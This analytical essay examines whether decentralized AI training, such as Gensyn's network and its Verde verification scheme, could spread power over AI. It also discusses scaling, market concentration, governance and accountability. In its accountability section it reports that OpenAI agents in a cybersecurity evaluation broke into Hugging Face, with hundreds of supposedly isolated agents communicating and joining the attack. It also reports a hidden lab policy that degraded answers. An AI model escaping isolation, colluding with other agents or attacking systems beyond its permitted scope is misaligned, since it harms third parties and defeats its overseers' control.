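### Checking a stranger's work

A company that trains on its own machines has little reason to worry about cheating, but a buyer on an open network needs a way to catch dishonest sellers. Gensyn's current solution is Verde, which Arun and colleagues, including Fielding, described in a 2025 paper of the same name.

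Verde gives the same job to at least two providers. If they return the same result, the buyer accepts it. If they disagree, a referee finds where their calculations first differ. Suppose the job has a million steps. The referee first compares a short digital fingerprint of each provider's work at step 500,000. If the fingerprints match, the disagreement started later, and if they differ, it started earlier. The referee then checks the middle of the remaining stretch, and after about 20 rounds only one step is left. A similar search within that step finds the first operation on which they disagree, and the referee repeats that operation to see who was right.

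This only works if honest providers always get exactly the same result, which they ordinarily might not. Computers round numbers during calculations, so the order of a sum can change the answer. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting first gives 1. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and the discrepancies spread over millions of operations. Gensyn therefore wrote software that makes every chip use the same order.

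The referee does little work, but the buyer has to pay for the job at least twice. Fixing the order of arithmetic can also slow training. Reproducible training took about five times as long as usual for Gensyn's Open-1B. If that slowdown were typical, hiring two providers would take ten times the normal machine time. Even at the price Gensyn hoped for in 2022, a fifth of what Amazon charged, the buyer would pay twice as much as on Amazon. Occasional spot checks would be cheaper, but they could miss some cheating.

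Covenant-72B used a test that took less computation but was less exact. A validator applied some participants' updates to the model and measured whether the model's predictions improved on a small sample of text. To catch participants who copied others' work, it also checked whether an update helped more with the text assigned to that participant than with other text. According to Lidin and colleagues, about 24 participants submitted updates in an average round, and the system used updates from about 17. This test can reject useless work, but a harmful change that also improved predictions might get through.

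Verde's guarantee is stronger but narrow. It holds only if at least one provider is honest, since two dishonest providers could agree on the same wrong answer. Verde checks only whether the calculations were done correctly, so it wouldn't flag a provider for using bad data or training a model that helps people commit fraud. It also doesn't keep the buyer's data private, because the providers need the data to do the work.

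### The forecast after 2026

Progress at the frontier continued after Fielding's interview. In November 2026, Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that an independent assessment had found Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year before. METR, which made the assessment, cautions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence was open to several interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

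Companies also kept buying chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year and still describes scale as the main story of AI progress. The spending alone doesn't refute Fielding, because he expected companies to keep spending to win users, and they need chips to serve those users as well as to train models. The continued gains are better evidence against him, unless they came from something other than larger training runs.

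In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in models' capabilities. Some of the Claude models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations had advanced the frontier. This is good evidence for part of Fielding's view, since a lab could make a better model without a much larger training run. It also suggests that decentralized projects are closer to the frontier than the comparison with Grok 4 implies.

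But better algorithms aren't the same as horizontal scaling, and finding them takes a lot of compute. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Karthik Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) uses a model in which progress depends almost equally on researchers' labor and on the compute they have for experiments. In that model, doubling only the compute speeds up progress by about 37 percent. A lab with a huge cluster can use it to test thousands of ideas, even if it never trains a single model on the whole cluster.

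Small projects may also benefit less from the same ideas. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help more as training runs get larger. In his made-up example, a technique improves efficiency by 10 percent in a tiny run but fourfold in a large one. If the best new techniques work like that, a decentralized project would need to grow before it could benefit fully, even if the labs published everything they knew.

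Vertical scaling probably does have a limit. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that, with existing technology, moving data between chips would make training runs of more than 2 × 10²⁸ operations inefficient. That is about 40 times the size of Grok 4's training run, so the technical limit was much further away than Fielding's talk of diminishing returns might suggest.

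Fielding was right that training could improve without simply getting bigger, and INTELLECT-2 and Covenant-72B show that some of the work can move to scattered machines. But there is little sign yet of his larger prediction, that horizontal scaling would become the normal way to build AI. The best decentralized models still trail far behind those from the labs, which can use the same methods to link their own data centers.

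## Would an open compute market spread power?

Even if strangers can use their machines to train good models cheaply and honestly, Fielding's conclusion holds only if control becomes more widely spread than it is now. An open market would let anyone sell compute, but it wouldn't determine who owns the machines, who makes the profit or who reaches the users.

### Who would own the machines

Gensyn's network would admit a data center with 100,000 GPUs on the same terms as a laptop. If large sellers can undercut small ones, an open market could still end up with only a few suppliers.

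Gensyn gave a reason to expect otherwise in 2022. Marketplaces that pay people to handle sign-ups and payments can't afford to deal with tiny suppliers, so most spare hardware stays out. Software that handled these tasks could bring those owners in. Gensyn also estimated that an hour of work on a V100 cost 28 cents on a personal machine and 40 cents in a data center. At its projected market price of 40 cents, the personal machine's owner would make a profit of 12 cents an hour and the data center would make none. But these old estimates for a single GPU are a poor guide to work like Covenant-72B's, which needed at least eight of Nvidia's newer chips at each site.

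Bitcoin mining, Fielding's own example, has been open to anyone since 2009. Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar found that the top 10 percent of miners controlled 90 percent of mining capacity, and that about 50 miners controlled half of it, as reported by Fortune (2021).

More recent figures cover pools, which combine the work of many miners and share the rewards so that small miners earn a steadier income. Over about a week in the autumn of 2026, the three largest pools produced 64 percent of new blocks, according to Hashrate Index, a mining data service. Foundry USA had 26.6 percent, AntPool 21 percent and F2Pool 16.4 percent. Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* gave the top three about 58 percent several months earlier, though luck can move the weekly figures by a few points.

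The hardware business is concentrated too, and opening the compute market to every GPU owner wouldn't change who makes the GPUs. *We watched social media concentrate* (Liberman and Liberman, 2026) puts Nvidia's share of the data-center GPU market at 85 percent. In Bitcoin, Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Pools for 2026* notes that Bitmain, the dominant maker of mining chips, owns the mining pool AntPool.

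Pool figures overstate how concentrated ownership is, because miners keep their own machines and can switch pools. The leading pool can also lose its place. b10c's *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* reports that Foundry mined its first blocks at the end of 2020 and was the largest pool a year later. Fielding could reply that he wants a market in which newcomers can overtake the leaders, even if shares are never equal.

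The Liberman brothers, who built a rival compute network called Gonka, make a similar argument. They think an open network doesn't need to beat the hyperscalers, because it "makes the hyperscalers optional". A customer who could leave Amazon can bargain with it without leaving. The threat to leave would mean little if the alternatives had hardly any capacity, but by the brothers' figures, companies other than Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 37 percent of the world's cloud capacity.

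That bargaining power is the best argument for an open compute market, and it doesn't require small owners to win.

Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hashrate Remains Concentrated As US, Russia, And China Hold 65% Share* (2026) reports that major Bitcoin miners are also switching to AI data centers because they expect higher profits. This supports Fielding's claim that people who know how to find electricity and run machines can supply AI compute. But these are large firms, and they are doing it without Gensyn's market. The hyperscalers could also sell on an open market, or keep their machines for themselves and use the same training methods across their own sites.

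Fielding doesn't promise that small owners will supply most of the compute. His company, Gensyn, has paused its training products, so its network provides no evidence yet of who would dominate.

### Where the money would go

Fielding told The Delphi Podcast who he thinks will profit from AI. Owners of chips and power will do well, because supply is limited and demand is practically endless. Companies that have the users will also do well, because people don't like to leave a chatbot that remembers them. He places the models in a "valley of decaying value" between the two. Competitors can distill a model by training their own on its answers, so its maker can't charge for it for long. He expects open-source models to fill the valley.

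There is good evidence that individual models lose value quickly. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Labs also worry that competitors will copy their models. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski describes a 2026 Anthropic policy that could worsen answers, without notice, for users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticized it.

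The labs' revenue is harder to interpret. Liberman and Liberman cite a report that two companies take the overwhelming majority of the revenue earned by AI-native companies. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), OpenAI, one of the largest labs, took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. So people will pay a lot for access to models, but selling that access isn't yet profitable. Fielding's theory would predict this if much of the money went to the owners of chips and data centers.

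The theory is hard to disprove, though, because Fielding could attribute any lab's success to its hold on users. Customers who can switch easily would provide a better test. A programmer whose software sends questions to a model may be able to change models in an afternoon. If such customers keep paying extra for the best closed model, they must value the model itself.

The best open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones, yet the labs that sell closed models still earn a lot of revenue, so even a short lead may be worth a lot. Each closed model loses value as open ones catch up, but a lab that keeps releasing better models could stay ahead indefinitely.

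If Fielding is right about profit, power would remain with the owners of scarce resources and the companies that have the users. An open compute market would directly challenge only the first group. Even for that group, his theory is hard to reconcile with Gensyn's 2022 prediction that competition would cut suppliers' margins. The two could both be true if many owners shared the profits and none could set the price, but that again requires dispersed ownership.

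Fielding's vision of personal models is a possible answer to user lock-in. If people kept their history in models they owned, no chatbot company could use it to keep them from leaving. But they would first have to get their existing history out of ChatGPT or start again without it.

### What kept the internet open

Konwinski's account of the internet supports Fielding's sense of urgency. Telecom and computing companies had every incentive to close the network, he writes, and it stayed open because of decisions by particular people. Vint Cerf helped develop protocols that let separate networks communicate, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it. Companies could then create products without the network owner's permission.

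David Clark, the internet's chief protocol architect from 1981 to 1989, puts more weight on how people behaved. In MIT CSAIL's *Internet Pioneer David Clark's Lessons for the AI Age*, he recalls the "bake-offs" that shaped the early protocols and the principle of "rough consensus and running code", under which engineers favored broad agreement and working software. He says the hardest problems were social rather than technical.

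This history fits Gensyn imperfectly. Nobody needs a special token to use TCP/IP, and the protocol doesn't take a cut of what people do with it. Gensyn's backers have a financial interest in its rules that the internet's engineers didn't have in theirs.

Neutral protocols don't stop one company from dominating the services built on them. The Liberman brothers worked at Snap in 2018, when its daily user numbers had stalled. Instagram had copied Snap's Stories feature two years earlier and was growing faster. Snap and Instagram could use the same open internet, but Instagram's owner, Meta, controlled the social graph, the record of who is connected to whom.

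The brothers conclude that AI is more vulnerable than social media, because anyone could start a new social platform, as TikTok did, but nobody can build AI without compute. That is a good reason to open up compute. But Snap was already built on an open network, and that didn't protect it from Meta.

Fielding's remedy for social media was an open standard that let people move between platforms. AI would need a similar standard for conversation histories, preferences and the agents that act for people. The lasting identities on Gensyn's test network are a small step toward one, but they wouldn't help someone leave ChatGPT unless OpenAI also supported the standard.

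### Who would answer for the harm

Compute governance is the idea that governments can regulate AI through the hardware it needs. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialized chips, few companies make them, and large data centers are hard to hide. A government can inspect a data center, set safety conditions and require the owner to report large training runs. If something goes wrong, the government knows which company to fine or sue.

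Gensyn's 2022 design needed "no administrative overseer or legal enforcement". Participants would still have to obey the law, but no single operator would be responsible for the whole network. The lack of a responsible operator matters less while decentralized training remains far behind the frontier. If decentralized training catches up, as Fielding predicts, the problem will become more serious as his technology improves.

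Criminals already use open models. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The agency said the attacks were faster and cheaper rather than new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. Open models made attacks easier, but attackers also got hold of models with restricted access.

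The labs have caused serious incidents themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. Having one company in charge didn't prevent the attack, but it gave METR a company to investigate and California one to sue, which the state did in November. On a permissionless network, it would be much harder to work out whom to investigate or sue.

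Concentrated control has its own dangers. Konwinski takes the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but he objects to a few companies deciding who may work at the frontier. He thinks Anthropic's mistake over the hidden policy was that it "assumed the decision was theirs to make". Giving the decision to governments wouldn't necessarily spread power much further. Liberman and Liberman estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute and China about 15 percent. American export controls on chips already affect which other countries can develop advanced AI.

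Fielding's preference for many models doesn't address misuse, but he could answer with Konwinski's argument that safety comes from finding and correcting errors, and that more researchers would find more of them. Konwinski compares this with aviation and medicine. But regulators in those fields can ground an aircraft or withdraw a drug, so the comparison supports giving more people access to advanced models while leaving someone able to intervene.

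### Who controls Gensyn's network

Someone also has to decide when a protocol's rules change. In 2022, Gensyn planned to have a foundation issue the token. An elected council would run the foundation, and token holders would vote on proposals. The council would at first be "tightly mapped" to the company's core staff and early community, then become more decentralized over time. Gensyn now marks that document as out of date.

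The token still carries governance rights. Kraken's *Crypto Asset Risk Disclosure* (2026), from an exchange that listed the token, says that holders govern the protocol's settings and upgrades. It gives this allocation:

| Holder | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|
| Community treasury | 40.4% |
| Investors | 29.6% |
| Team | 25.0% |
| Public sale | 3.0% |
| Test-network rewards | 2.0% |

If each token carried one vote, the team and investors would together have 54.6 percent of the votes, or about 92 percent if the treasury didn't vote. Fielding said in the Gensyn Foundation's announcement that the public sale allowed a focus on "fair distribution", but the sale was one of the smallest allocations.

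Insiders won't hold their majority right away. An anonymous review, Own Your Mind's *Gensyn*, reports that the team and investors must wait 12 months for their tokens, which then unlock over two years. When the token launched, Binance estimated that the public held about 6 percent of the total supply as tradable tokens, while institutions and the project itself held about 4 percent. That balance will shift as the other tokens unlock, probably starting in spring 2027.

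It's less clear how anyone would use these votes. In June 2026, the index of Gensyn's documentation listed no page on voting or governance. By contrast, Gonka's *Proposals* explains that software upgrades and changes to the network's settings go to a vote on the blockchain.

Control of the blockchain matters too. Gensyn's chain processes transactions separately from Ethereum and periodically records them there, so somebody has to put them in order. *Decentralization Factors for Token Consensus Protocols*, a checklist from the law firm Latham & Watkins, includes whether the company controls that step. Own Your Mind found in April 2026 that Gensyn hadn't disclosed who controlled the ordering, and thought the team might be able to change or pause the network's contracts. That was before the main network launched, so the arrangements may have changed.

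Fielding could reply that unhappy users can copy the open-source code and start their own network. That threat would limit what insiders could do, but the new network would start without the old one's buyers and sellers and would have to replace any proprietary components.

### Other ways to spread power

Competition law could address both places where Fielding expects power to concentrate. Authorities could stop a cloud company from favoring its own AI lab, block mergers, or require a chatbot company to let users take their histories to other services. That last measure would help loosen the company's hold on its users, which an open compute market would barely affect. But cases can take years, and competition law wouldn't create any new compute. The Liberman brothers also point out that no antitrust mechanism exists for countries.

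Public compute would add capacity for people who can't afford the market price. Konwinski proposes a research commons with frontier-scale compute, paid for by governments, philanthropists and companies. He accepts that it wouldn't match the largest labs' budgets, but thinks researchers could use it to explore methods those labs overlook. A government could hold the operator of the commons responsible, but the operator would decide who could use the machines, so researchers would still need its permission.

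Open-weight releases would give people capable models without their having to pay for pre-training. This weakens the makers of closed models most directly, but it depends on companies continuing to release their work. Fielding says Meta did so partly to get free improvements and good publicity, and a company could stop if those reasons no longer applied. Nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once it is released. Open-weight models would suit Fielding's market, because people who download a large model still need somewhere affordable to run it and train it further.
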